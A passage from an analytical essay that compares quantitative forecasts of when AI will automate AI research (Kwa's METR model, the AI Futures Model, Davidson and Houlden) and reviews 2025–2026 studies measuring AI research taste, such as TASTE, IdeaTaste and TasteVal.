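To avoid this, the forecaster would have to raise the requirement for full automation, say from 10³⁶ to 10³⁸. But on a straight line between 20% and 100%, this would also raise the requirement for the other tasks. AI would reach 80% at 10^36.5 instead of 10³⁵, so a belief about taste would make the rest of research, including coding, about 30 times more demanding to automate. The forecaster needs a line that bends after coding. *GATE* could accommodate one, since Epoch AI says its framework works with any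 curve, but someone would have to estimate the bend, which would in effect be a taste parameter.

Even a bent line would only show when AI can do the work of choosing experiments, not how much better than people it might become at choosing them. Once AI can do a task in these models, further progress lets it do more of that task with the same resources. The AI Futures Model has a separate variable for taste partly so that better choices can make each experiment more valuable. Epoch AI acknowledges a related weakness in *GATE*, whose single measure of effective compute can't distinguish improvements that let AI do existing work with fewer resources from breakthroughs that make new kinds of work possible.

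### Kwa's eight parameters

The model that Kwa published with METR in February 2026 also has a single scale, but that scale covers only AI research. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. He wanted a model that was easier to understand and didn't depend on time horizons. In the AI Futures Model, changing only the parameter for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

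Kwa calls the automated share of research f. It follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises towards 100% without ever getting there. The curve is easiest to read as a ratio of automated to unautomated work:

f/(1 − f) = (E/E₅₀)^v,

where E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI automates half the work, and v is the speed at which more effective compute leads to more automation. Software efficiency S then grows according to

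rate of change of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

L is human labour, C is compute, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute contribute.

The term L/(1 − f) is Amdahl's law again, with the assumption that AI does its tasks so fast that they never cause a delay. The labour speed-up is 2 at 50% automation, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Going from 50% to 90% therefore multiplies labour productivity by five, while the smaller step from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten.

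The last few percentage points of automation also require the largest increases in effective compute. Kwa gives the slowness of automation, 1/v, a range of 1.5 to 4.2. The table shows how much effective compute each level of automation requires, relative to the amount required for AI to do half the work.

| Automated share f | Labour speed-up 1/(1 − f) | Effective compute if 1/v = 1.5 | If 1/v = 3 | If 1/v = 4.2 |
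|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 27 | 730 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 990 | 970,000 | 240 million |

Kwa assumes that in early 2026 software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute is growing 13-fold. If that rate stayed constant and 1/v were 3, going from 50% to 90% would take 2.6 years and going from 90% to 99% would take another 2.8. In the model, automation raises the rate, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and slower compute growth after 2029 lower it.

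Kwa's ranges imply that α is between about 0.1 and 0.35. With the same staff and compute, a laboratory that automated 99% of its research would have a labour speed-up of 100 but would work only 1.6 to 5 times as fast as one with no automation. This is far below AI 2027's multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In Kwa's model, most of the growth in research output has to come from a combination of automation, more staff and more compute.

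Kwa starts with an automated share of 25–50% in January 2026. His median date for 99% automation is either the middle or the end of 2032, as the note gives both. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times the research output.

### What moves Kwa's date

The date depends most on β and 1/v. Diminishing returns alone don't delay it very far, since a β of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, still gives 2034. Slow automation alone pushes the date into 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, the value at which going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times the efficiency. A date after 2036 requires both β and 1/v to be high.

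One might expect a lot to depend on how much labour contributes compared with compute, given the dispute over whether extra labour can make up for scarce chips. But both inputs grow quickly in this model, so shifting weight from one to the other changes little. Kwa's assumptions imply that compute will be roughly 150 times its 2026 level by 2032. Human labour will have grown about tenfold, and if automation has gone from 40% to 99%, it will have made that labour about 60 times as effective, for a total of about 600. With exponents of 0.1 for labour and 0.8 for compute, research output grows

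600^0.1 × 150^0.8 ≈ 100 times.

With 0.3 and 0.6 it grows about 140 times. Tripling labour's share therefore adds only about a third to output.

This result depends on a steady supply of new chips. If compute stopped growing, labour would be the only input still increasing, and its share would matter a great deal. The forecast covers six or more years, so its insensitivity to labour's share shouldn't be assumed to hold over a four-month gap in which a laboratory gets hardly any new chips.

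Kwa deliberately made several assumptions conservative. He keeps automation below 100% and rules out any substitution between tasks. Ruling out substitution matters more as automation nears completion. The table compares his speed-up with those from the other two formulas.

| Share automated | Kwa: all AI research | AI Futures Model: coding only | Davidson's upper limit: all research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
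| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |

None of the three columns accounts for compute shortages, and little data supports any of the formulas at the bottom of the table. The models' results differ by a factor of four when AI does half the work and by a factor of 10,000 when it does 99%, so the choice of formula matters most in the last stretch of automation, which probably includes research taste.

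Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down. This seems too strong, because he took his parameter values partly from other forecasting models and partly from asking around, so some of the agreement between his results and theirs was built in. He also says that testing his model on past data probably isn't feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

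### Why Kwa drops research taste

Kwa treats early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding requires. A programmer who has a week to speed up a training run must decide what to measure first and when to give up on an approach, and a researcher makes the same kinds of decisions over a longer period. If coding agents learn to plan longer projects, they will also pick up some taste. Kwa leaves out the more advanced taste that might set the best researchers apart.

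This is reasonable for predicting roughly when AI will do nearly all the research, but it doesn't predict the gap between coding and research, because the model doesn't specify which tasks are coding. In the constant-growth example above, the gap depends entirely on which levels of automation one picks as the milestones. It is 2.8 years if 90% automation counts as an automated coder and 99% as a SAR, but 1.8 years if the milestones are 80% and 95%.

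Leaving out research taste also limits what Kwa's model can predict after the SAR. In the AI Futures Model, doubling research taste doubles research effort. The closest equivalent in Kwa's model, doubling the labour on the remaining tasks, raises research output by only 7% to 27%. No setting of his eight parameters can represent an AI that learns twice as much from the same experiments.

### Starting from automated research

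Davidson and Houlden, whose work AI Futures Project contrasts with its own, model that later period. They ask how far AI could improve its own software, with no additional compute, once it has automated all of AI research. They start with a laboratory that has replaced every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Because they assume that the laboratory has already crossed the gap, their model can't predict how long the crossing takes.

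Davidson and Houlden estimate that this workforce would initially make software progress 8 times faster than it was in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model had given estimates of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure to be conservative, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easier improvements.

The pace of progress then depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Because better software amounts to more AI labour, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they think there is about a 60% chance that progress accelerates, at least initially.

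At the median, the acceleration is slight. Doubling the amount of AI labour makes research only 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times faster, because so many copies working in parallel get in each other's way and share the same compute. Each doubling of software changes the speed of progress by a factor of

2^(0.3 × (1 − 1/1.2)) ≈ 1.04,

so each doubling is initially only about 4% faster than the one before. As software gets closer to its limits, r falls and progress eventually slows. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of ordinary AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years' worth. The initial speed-up accounts for much of this. Eight times the usual software progress for a year equals about four years of ordinary progress, since half of the ordinary kind comes from growth in compute.

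Davidson and Houlden's model also starts before the end of the gap as the other models define it. Its AIs are only as capable as the researchers they replace, whereas a SAR has to match the best researchers. They think their automated laboratory is probably closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder than to its SAR. In the AI Futures Model's terms, some of the improvement from ordinary taste to the best human taste would therefore happen after Davidson and Houlden's model begins.

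They convert that climb into an equivalent increase in the number of researchers. If an improvement in capability speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. At the median setting, doubling the speed of research would take about ten times as many copies, so an improvement in taste that doubled the speed would count as more than three doublings. Taste can therefore contribute a lot to r, but the best data behind r measure how efficiently researchers have learned to train computer-vision systems. Davidson and Houlden had to adjust for everything else by judgement, including how quickly AI would get better at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Model instead estimates taste directly.

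## Where do slow feedback and weak verifiability enter the models?

A laboratory can test code in minutes, but testing a research idea may require a costly experiment, and judging a whole research direction may take years. This difference in *verifiability*, or how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can check a piece of work, matters because laboratories train AI partly by reinforcement learning. The AI attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Automatic tests can score a thousand attempts at fixing a bug overnight, but scoring a thousand research ideas would take about 19 years if each needed a week on the same set of chips.

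The scores would also be less reliable. Bugs or luck can determine whether an idea succeeds, regardless of its quality, and the laboratory rarely learns what would have happened if it had backed a different idea. A simulated laboratory doesn't solve this. The essay *Does AI speed up research?* points out that researchers can't reinvent the whole tree of technology inside a training environment, and that an idea's value often depends on what later work builds on it.

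An easier option is to score a proxy for research quality. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, but calls it a flawed metric. An AI trained to maximise citations might just learn which topics are fashionable.

### Training an AI to judge research

Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss this problem in terms of *ground truth*, a reliable answer to score the AI against. Some of the training tasks they suggest for research get around the lack of it better than others.

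An AI can practise predicting the results of experiments before they run, because each prediction can be scored exactly and a laboratory has plenty of experiments. This trains it to judge ideas rather than come up with them, a difference that *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on experimentation and research taste, compares to that between a food critic and a chef. Good judgement would still be useful, because the AI could generate many mediocre ideas and keep the best. Replicating a published paper also has a known answer, but somebody else has already chosen the question. Of these tasks, predicting the past six months' breakthroughs comes closest to choosing a research direction, but six months contain few breakthroughs, and the AI gets no credit for a neglected idea that would have worked better.

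Kokotajlo and Lifland's main reply is that coding has part of the same problem. For example, code should be secure, clean, and do what the project's lead scientist intended. Tests can't fully check any of these qualities, and a security flaw may stay hidden for years. Since their forecast starts from an AI that already codes as well as the best human, the laboratory must have found some way to train for these qualities. It may then be able to use the same method for research, with a bit of tinkering.

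The strength of this argument depends on what the method was. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect coding to be easier to automate because AIs can learn from so much human-written code. If the superhuman coder (SC) learned to write clean code mainly by imitating good programmers, the method won't carry over well to research, because researchers publish their results but seldom record why they rejected the ideas they never tried. If experienced engineers scored the AI's code instead, experienced researchers could score research plans just as quickly, but their scores would be predictions that only experiments could confirm.

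The argument is weaker for the AI Futures Model's automated coder (AC). An AC only has to match the coding staff's overall productivity, so it could make up for poor judgement about design by doing an enormous amount of work that tests can check. Its arrival therefore wouldn't show that anyone had learned to train an AI without reliable scores.

If tinkering doesn't solve the problem, Kokotajlo and Lifland count it as a scientific obstacle, which they expect to be overcome within years, not decades, as earlier ones were. Kokotajlo made a broader version of this argument in AI Futures Project's December 2025 announcement. He is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, because AI has overcome one supposed limit after another. But he takes seriously the claims that AI is limited in learning continually on the job and in learning from few examples. He wouldn't be surprised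 if AI had come only a small fraction of the way to human level on either.

But he isn't sure that automating research requires them. He thinks it quite plausible that much larger versions of current systems, trained on far longer and more varied tasks, could do all or almost all of AI research. They might make up for learning slowly by pooling the experience of every deployed copy, and for not learning on the job by keeping huge files of notes, regularly updating their weights, and quickly building new training environments.

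Pooling would give the AI much more experience, but experience teaches research judgement only if somebody eventually finds out which judgements were right.

A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* doubts that reinforcement learning generalises. On a chess leaderboard for language models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1,033, while the commenter puts an ordinary club player at 1,500. The commenter is sure that a laboratory could train a language model to play chess well, but concludes that heavy training in something else doesn't automatically produce that skill.

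Research is much closer to coding than chess is, so the example probably exaggerates how little would carry over. Still, a laboratory that wanted a better chess player could train one directly, because every game ends with a clear result. Research taste is harder to train directly, so the laboratory depends more on skills carrying over from other training. Kokotajlo guesses that they will, and he expects research taste to be improving significantly by the time highly autonomous agents have made coding 10 or 100 times faster.

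Lifland replied to the sceptic that he finds such arguments valuable but gives more weight to extrapolating trends. That is reasonable for coding, where trends exist. But he told AXRP that hardly anyone has publicly studied how quickly AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general.

### Why the obstacle adds only two months

Suppose AI 2027's scientific obstacle, that research judgement needs entirely new training methods, were certain instead of 30% likely. People alone would then need five years to get from the SC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Dividing by the rising multiplier, as before, reduces this to six months, only about two months longer than AI 2027's median of four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range of 2 to 15 years for people alone becomes two and a half to 18 months.

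The change is small mainly because the multiplier averages about 10 over the step, so each extra year of human work adds only about five weeks. A smaller reason is that AI 2027 uses the same estimate, about five years, for skills that only need more compute to train. Being unable to score research therefore adds no more time than lacking compute.

Weak verifiability would matter much more if it took people decades to overcome, or if it also lowered the multiplier. The multiplier of 5 comes mostly from running experiments faster and with less waste. A laboratory testing a new way to train research judgement would have to train an AI with it, let the AI choose some research, and wait to see whether the choices were good. SCs could shorten parts of this process, but perhaps not by a factor of 5. Research would not speed up further until the laboratory had at least partly overcome weak verifiability.

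The table shows the gap under different assumptions. A constant multiplier of 2 is only an illustration of what might happen if good coders were little help with this problem.

| Human-only years | Multiplier rises from 5 to 25 | Multiplier stays at 5 | Multiplier stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
| 20 | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |
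| 30 | 3 years | 6 years | 15 years |

AI 2027 estimates the human-only years and the multiplier separately, but slow feedback would probably affect both. If people need 20 years because each attempt takes so long to evaluate, faster coding won't help them much. The right-hand column is still pessimistic, because tasks such as predicting experimental results would give the laboratory some quick feedback. A gap of one to four years seems easier to defend for someone who takes the obstacle seriously, and even that is several times AI 2027's median.

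### Hidden in two parameters

The AI Futures Model doesn't treat a scientific obstacle as a separate case. If research judgement is hard to train, a forecaster can represent this only as worse research taste when the automated coder (AC) arrives or as slower improvement in taste afterwards. METR's simpler model doesn't separate taste from coding, so a forecaster could only slow down automation as a whole.

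Slower improvement in research taste has a large effect in the AI Futures Model. In the median case, an AI that starts with the median researcher's taste needs 2.3 tenfold increases in effective compute to match the top researcher. If weak feedback halved the exponent that links taste to effective compute, the AI would need 4.6 tenfold increases. Without more training compute, the laboratory's total research effort over time would then have to grow 28-fold instead of about fivefold. A belief that adds two months to AI 2027's forecast could therefore add years to the AI Futures Model's forecast.

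The developers may also have set the exponent too high. They based it partly on AI's progress in other fields, which they could measure only where someone had found a way to score AI and people on the same task. If AI learns faster where scoring is easy, these fields are a biased sample, and taste will improve more slowly than progress in them suggests. The developers' wide uncertainty doesn't correct for this, because the middle of their range would be too high.

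The model doesn't represent limits on training data either. In the December announcement from AI Futures Project, Lifland says it implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. He thinks data could hold progress back more or less than the model assumes, and guesses that modelling it would make the forecast a bit later, at least if AI-generated data can't fully replace human data. He moved his median date for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 mainly because of this and unknown mistakes in the model.

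That adjustment changes when the gap starts but not how long it lasts. Lifland made his forecast for the period after the AC faster than the model's, and the main reasons he gives are unrelated to data. But a shortage of data seems more likely to matter after the AC than before it. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, whereas good researchers leave few records of how they choose between ideas. The people best able to write training examples are the few whose taste the AI has to match, and writing examples takes them away from research.

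How much the omission matters depends on how much of AI's recent progress came from data. The sceptic with the chess example cites reports that laboratories spend billions of dollars on data made by people, including proofs in which mathematicians write out every step, and regards this as a one-off gain that can't continue at the same pace. Another participant replies with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants made training about 25 times faster in under two years, which the participant takes as proof that algorithms also improve without better data. The contest is good evidence about training efficiency but weak evidence about taste, because contestants soon learn whether their idea worked.

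The sceptic also argues that if long tasks are hard to build into a benchmark, they will be just as hard to build into training. Lifland answers that his allowance for data covers this. But that allowance applies only to the forecast date of the automated coder (AC), even though the tasks that resemble research directions are the longest.

### Taste that goes out of date

*You can't skip exploration* develops the objection its author raised in that discussion, that taste comes from experiments and goes out of date. The essay divides research into how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. General habits such as open-mindedness carry over from one field to another, but the detailed feel for which experiments will be informative does not. Even an expert who moves to a new field almost always has to get to know it before contributing.

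Taste can lose its value very quickly in a field that moves as fast as AI. Faster thinking might make up for some of the loss. The participant suspects, but isn't sure, that the benefits of faster thinking fall off sharply until new results come in.

In the AI Futures Model, a laboratory could improve its AI's research taste by buying chips for a bigger training run, without doing any more experiments. According to the essay, the bigger model might reason better about old results but still lack intuition about what works at the new scale.

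One simple way to put this view into an equation is

rate of change of T = q × X − k × g × T.

T is taste and X is experiment throughput. The AI gains an amount q from each experiment and loses taste as the field moves on, where g is how fast the field moves and k is how much of the AI's taste each step makes obsolete. If the field moves in proportion to research effort, so that g = T × X, the equation becomes

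rate of change of T = X × (q − k × T²).

Taste then stops improving when it reaches √(q/k).

Running more experiments teaches the AI faster but also makes its old lessons obsolete faster, so automated coding would help the AI reach this ceiling sooner without raising it. If the median researcher, with a taste of 1, is at the ceiling, an AI would have to learn 3.7² ≈ 14 times as much from each experiment to reach the top researcher's taste of 3.7. An AI that learned no more efficiently than the median researcher would not become a SAR, however well it coded, until somebody improved the way it learns. In this case the gap could be much longer than the AI Futures Model predicts.

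But the same equation can give a shorter gap, because copies of an AI can share everything they learn. Suppose a laboratory has ten equal teams and each researcher learns only from their own team's experiments. AI copies that pooled the results would each learn from ten times as many experiments. That would raise their ceiling by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2, most of the way to the top researcher's level. This example exaggerates the advantage, since human researchers also learn from their colleagues. The essay lists other advantages, such as far more total experience than any human career allows and much more time to think about each result.

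An AI could also start learning from laboratory notes and expert interviews, although people usually learn more by doing research than by reading about it, and much of what experts know is unwritten or secret. AI research suits learning by doing because its experiments already run on computers, where an AI can watch them. If coding agents have run most of a laboratory's experiments for a year before they qualify as an AC, they might start the gap with better taste than the model assumes. Another participant in the discussion adds that human researchers should also develop taste faster, now that coding agents let them run many more experiments.

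Which effect is stronger depends largely on k, which nobody has measured. If lessons from small models and old methods stay useful for a long time, k is small and the ceiling is far above human level. Omitting the ceiling then makes little difference to the AI Futures Model over a gap of a year or two. If each new generation of models makes most of those lessons obsolete, the ceiling could be close to the current level of human researchers.

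The equation also assumes that lessons arrive immediately. If a lesson loses half its value every year and takes two years to arrive, only a quarter of its value is left. In a takeoff, lessons would lose value faster, but some experiments would take just as long because each has to finish before the next can start. AI would then improve fastest at the judgements it can check quickly. It might be better than any human at choosing this week's experiments but mediocre at choosing a research programme for the next two years. The AI Futures Model can't represent such an AI because it uses a single number for taste.

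## What evidence is there on how fast AI gains research taste?

The AI Futures Model's prediction of the gap between automated coding and automated research depends on how far the best researchers' taste exceeds the median researcher's, how good the AI's taste is when the automated coder (AC) arrives, and how quickly that taste improves with effective compute. When the forecasters chose these values, hardly anyone had tested AI's research taste directly, so they relied on surveys of researchers and on AI's progress in other fields. Several groups published direct tests in 2026, and one found taste improving about four times as fast as the model's median setting implies.

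### How much better the best researchers are

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people than if everyone were as good as the median. They expected an answer of about 4 times, but the median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from better choice of experiments. That leaves a factor of about 1.9 for everything else, such as better coding.

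Real laboratories employ a mixture of people, so AI 2027 also needed an estimate of where today's staff stand between those extremes. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that they were halfway in multiplicative terms, so raising everyone to the level of the best would speed up research by √6.25 = 2.5 times. The AI Futures Model instead gives the top researcher a taste of 3.7 and averages over the staff, which puts the laboratory's present taste at only 1.09. The halfway assumption would put it at √3.7 ≈ 1.9. An AI that made every decision as well as the top researcher would then multiply research effort by 1.9, compared with 3.4 in the AI Futures Model. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, although the choice changes the estimated value of a superhuman AI researcher's (SAR's) taste by a factor of nearly two.

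The survey is also weak evidence for the size of the human range. A researcher may look brilliant because of luck, or because the laboratory gave them more chips, and eight people's impressions can't correct for that. The later survey of 12 people, which supports the AI Futures Model's assumption that taste keeps rising exponentially up to the best humans, has the same problem. Both surveys can help estimate how much AI's research taste has to improve, but they don't measure how fast it improves.

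### A growth rate borrowed from exams and games

To estimate how fast AI gains research taste, the developers looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on "a variety of metrics", which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* doesn't list. Their median setting multiplies taste by about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Since each standard deviation among human researchers multiplies taste by about 1.5, AI gains about 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

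Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* combines several comparisons to reach a similar figure of about 1.2, with "huge error bars". Lifland commented on it before publication. The last column of the table converts each comparison into the number of tenfold increases an AI would need to get from the median researcher to the top one, who are 3.1 standard deviations apart in the AI Futures Model.

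| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases from median to top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | About 1 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | About 1 | 3.1 |
| AlphaGo Zero at different points in its training | 2 to 4 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| IQ and brain size in humans | 2 to 6 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| AI Futures Model, median setting | 1.35 | 2.3 |

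The size of the improvement varies even between exams. GPT-4 probably had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. It scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, but 1.4 standard deviations higher on the verbal part of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools.

All the AI comparisons come from tests with exact scores, so they probably overstate how quickly AI would gain research taste, which is much harder to score. AlphaGo Zero, for example, could train on any number of games against itself, and every game had a clear winner.

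Redwood Research also expects standard deviations to overstate progress near the top of the human range. An alternative is to measure rank, assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank in a profession 20-fold. Redwood's example is a field of 2 million people in which a laboratory's median employee is 1.5 standard deviations above the middle and its best few researchers are 4.5 above. If each tenfold increase adds 1.2 standard deviations, an AI needs 2.5 tenfold increases to get from the median employee's level to that of the best researchers. Measured by rank, the AI has to move from about 130,000th place to about 7th, which takes 3.3 tenfold increases. The slower estimate may be more accurate for the gap between an AC and a SAR, since that gap ends at the top of the human range.

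AI has not crossed the range of human performance at a standard speed in other fields either. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that AI took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for Go. AI took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at recognising what photographs show, according to AI Impacts (2020). These times partly reflect how quickly computers improved and how much effort people put in, so they can't be converted directly into progress per unit of effective compute. But they vary so much that it is hard to believe there is a typical crossing time that research taste will follow.

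### Agreement with human researchers

A direct test of research taste needs a standard for good taste, and the easiest one to use is what experienced researchers prefer. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, applied this standard to AI safety research. Ten researchers scored AI-written research proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and then scored them again. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five. Other researchers preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

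Models released from October 2025 to the summer of 2026 made the same choice in 41% to 60% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Only Anthropic's Fable 5, at 60%, did better than chance, and only narrowly. Anthropic's later model, Opus 5, did not. The results therefore show no trend that a forecaster could extrapolate.

Some of this poor performance may be easy to correct. The AI had written each proposal in answer to a question. Baig and colleagues told the models not to judge how well the proposals answered their questions, but the models did so anyway. When the researchers removed the questions, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A future model could therefore score much higher just by following instructions better.

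The human judgments used as the standard are also unreliable, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. A model that guessed at random on an ordinary pair of proposals would match a given researcher's choice almost as often as another researcher would.

Models can learn to match expert verdicts by training on past ones. In one test, models sorted pitches for management research into four tiers, defined by where the work was published. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Eleven frontier models averaged 31%, and a majority vote among 48 expert gatekeepers scored 42%. A small model trained on earlier publication decisions reached 59%. The best models trained this way for seven other social sciences scored between 55% and 86%.

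This partly supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's hope that laboratories will find a way to train research judgement without perfect scores. But the training rewards a model for predicting journals' decisions, even when those decisions were wrong. AI laboratories also lack a comparable record for their own field, because much of their research is secret and no outsider has ranked it.

AI may be better at finding a fashionable area than at deciding what to do in it. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, and compared the proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. Giving the models more background or having them write more proposals barely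 helped.

An idea that nobody pursued may have been better than those that people did, so a model whose choices differ from researchers' choices doesn't necessarily have bad taste. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, therefore don't treat human choices as correct. They offer a model the next step that a paper's authors recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. They then distinguish models that consistently disagree with the authors, which may have a different taste, from models that keep changing their answers, which probably have no real preference.

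These tests can suggest whether an AI's judgement resembles a researcher's, which is loosely relevant to how much taste it will have when the automated coder (AC) arrives. But they can't provide the number required for the AI Futures Model, which defines taste as the progress a researcher gets from each experiment. Nobody knows how much extra progress comes from agreeing with experts 60% of the time instead of 50%.

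### Predictions checked against results

A stricter test is to have an AI predict a result that researchers can check. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a model reads about two research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safeguards, and predicts which works better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers.

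Researchers have also begun to train models for this task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training fairly small models on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, where the published scores determine the winner. This is close to an exercise that Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested for training a SAR. Leaderboards provide many examples, but mostly of ideas that worked well enough to be published, whereas researchers spend much more of their time rejecting ideas that never would be.

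*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes a blind comparison in which expert researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than human ideas. When researchers later carried out the ideas, the AI's advantage disappeared. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Model had cited this line of work as evidence that models from early 2025 already had roughly the taste of a PhD student at a top institution. The results after execution are compatible with rough parity, but they provide little evidence about how AI compares with the staff of a leading laboratory.

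Kanke tested whether AI agents can tell which of their own ideas are worth trying. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. They ranked each set of five and predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, with up to 45 minutes on one chip. Three AI models judged the results.

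The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but thought only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. An agent's top choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' predictions were better than assuming the average success rate. However, a fresh copy of the same model, which hadn't searched the literature or read the code, did about as well as the agents.

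An AI could make up for mediocre ideas by generating many and keeping the best, but only if it can recognise the best. The agents' ideas also lacked variety. On one paper, the four larger models all put the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as a team, so running more copies would have added little.

Kanke's test is closer to measuring payoff than the agreement tests are, because the experiments were actually run. But AI judges rated the value of the results, and nobody followed up to see whether they led to anything useful. The test could help estimate AI's starting taste, but not how quickly taste improves, because it compares models available at about the same time.

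### A trend in how much compute AI needs

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to measuring taste as defined in the AI Futures Model. It measures how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given result. If the best human expert reaches a score after 20 hours on a chip and an AI reaches it after 10, the AI has a *compute multiplier* of 2. In the AI Futures Model, doubling taste likewise halves the experiments needed for the same progress.

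The AI under test designs experiments and leaves all the coding to a separate agent, which is the same in every run. The agent runs each experiment on a single H100 chip and reports back. The AI then interprets the report and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many with recent experience at leading laboratories, to do the same tasks with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

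Of the 20 models tested, released between 2023 and 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025. Since then it has doubled every three months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

The older trend closely matches the AI Futures Model. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa assumes for early 2026, taste doubles about every 13 months under the model's median setting. The newer trend is more than four times as fast. Going from the median researcher's taste to the top researcher's requires 1.9 doublings, which would take 2.2 years at the older pace but less than six months at the newer one.

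Jaffe and Sherburn put the newer trend into the AI Futures Model as an illustration. This raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that the recent pace will continue and that the eight tasks represent research at a frontier laboratory.

The recent pace is based on only about nine months of models, or three doublings. Another measure from the same experiments, the models' final scores relative to the experts', ignoring how much compute they used, shows no acceleration. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Part of the difference may come from the shape of the learning curves. If scores rise slowly towards the end of a run, an AI that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.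 A modest improvement in results can then mean a large saving in compute. This saving is the quantity the forecasting model needs, but it could be much smaller on research problems where more compute keeps improving results.

The human baseline doesn't exactly match the AI Futures Model's scale either. With about three experts per task, the best would typically be 0.85 standard deviations above the median, which is a taste of about 1.4. If the experts were typical of laboratory researchers, Opus 5.5 would have a taste of about 2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.3, compared with 3.7 for the top researcher. The statistical interval alone runs from 1.6 to 6.2, so Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from moderately better than the median researcher to well beyond the best.

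Even the high end wouldn't make Opus 5.5 a SAR, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. They also deliberately picked tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, where one would expect AI to improve fastest. Their test covers designing experiments and interpreting results, but not deciding which problems a laboratory should use its chips on. Laboratories don't seem to have handed that decision to AI. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment of agents inside four frontier laboratories, which found no sign that these companies let agents decide what to research or how to spend the budget.

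A single number for taste doesn't distinguish designing experiments from choosing problems. If AI can already design experiments better than most researchers, a laboratory can benefit from that before it has an AC, and much of the rise in taste in the AI Futures Model would happen before the gap began. The length of the gap would then depend mainly on how quickly AI learned to choose problems, and none of these tests provides a growth rate for that skill.

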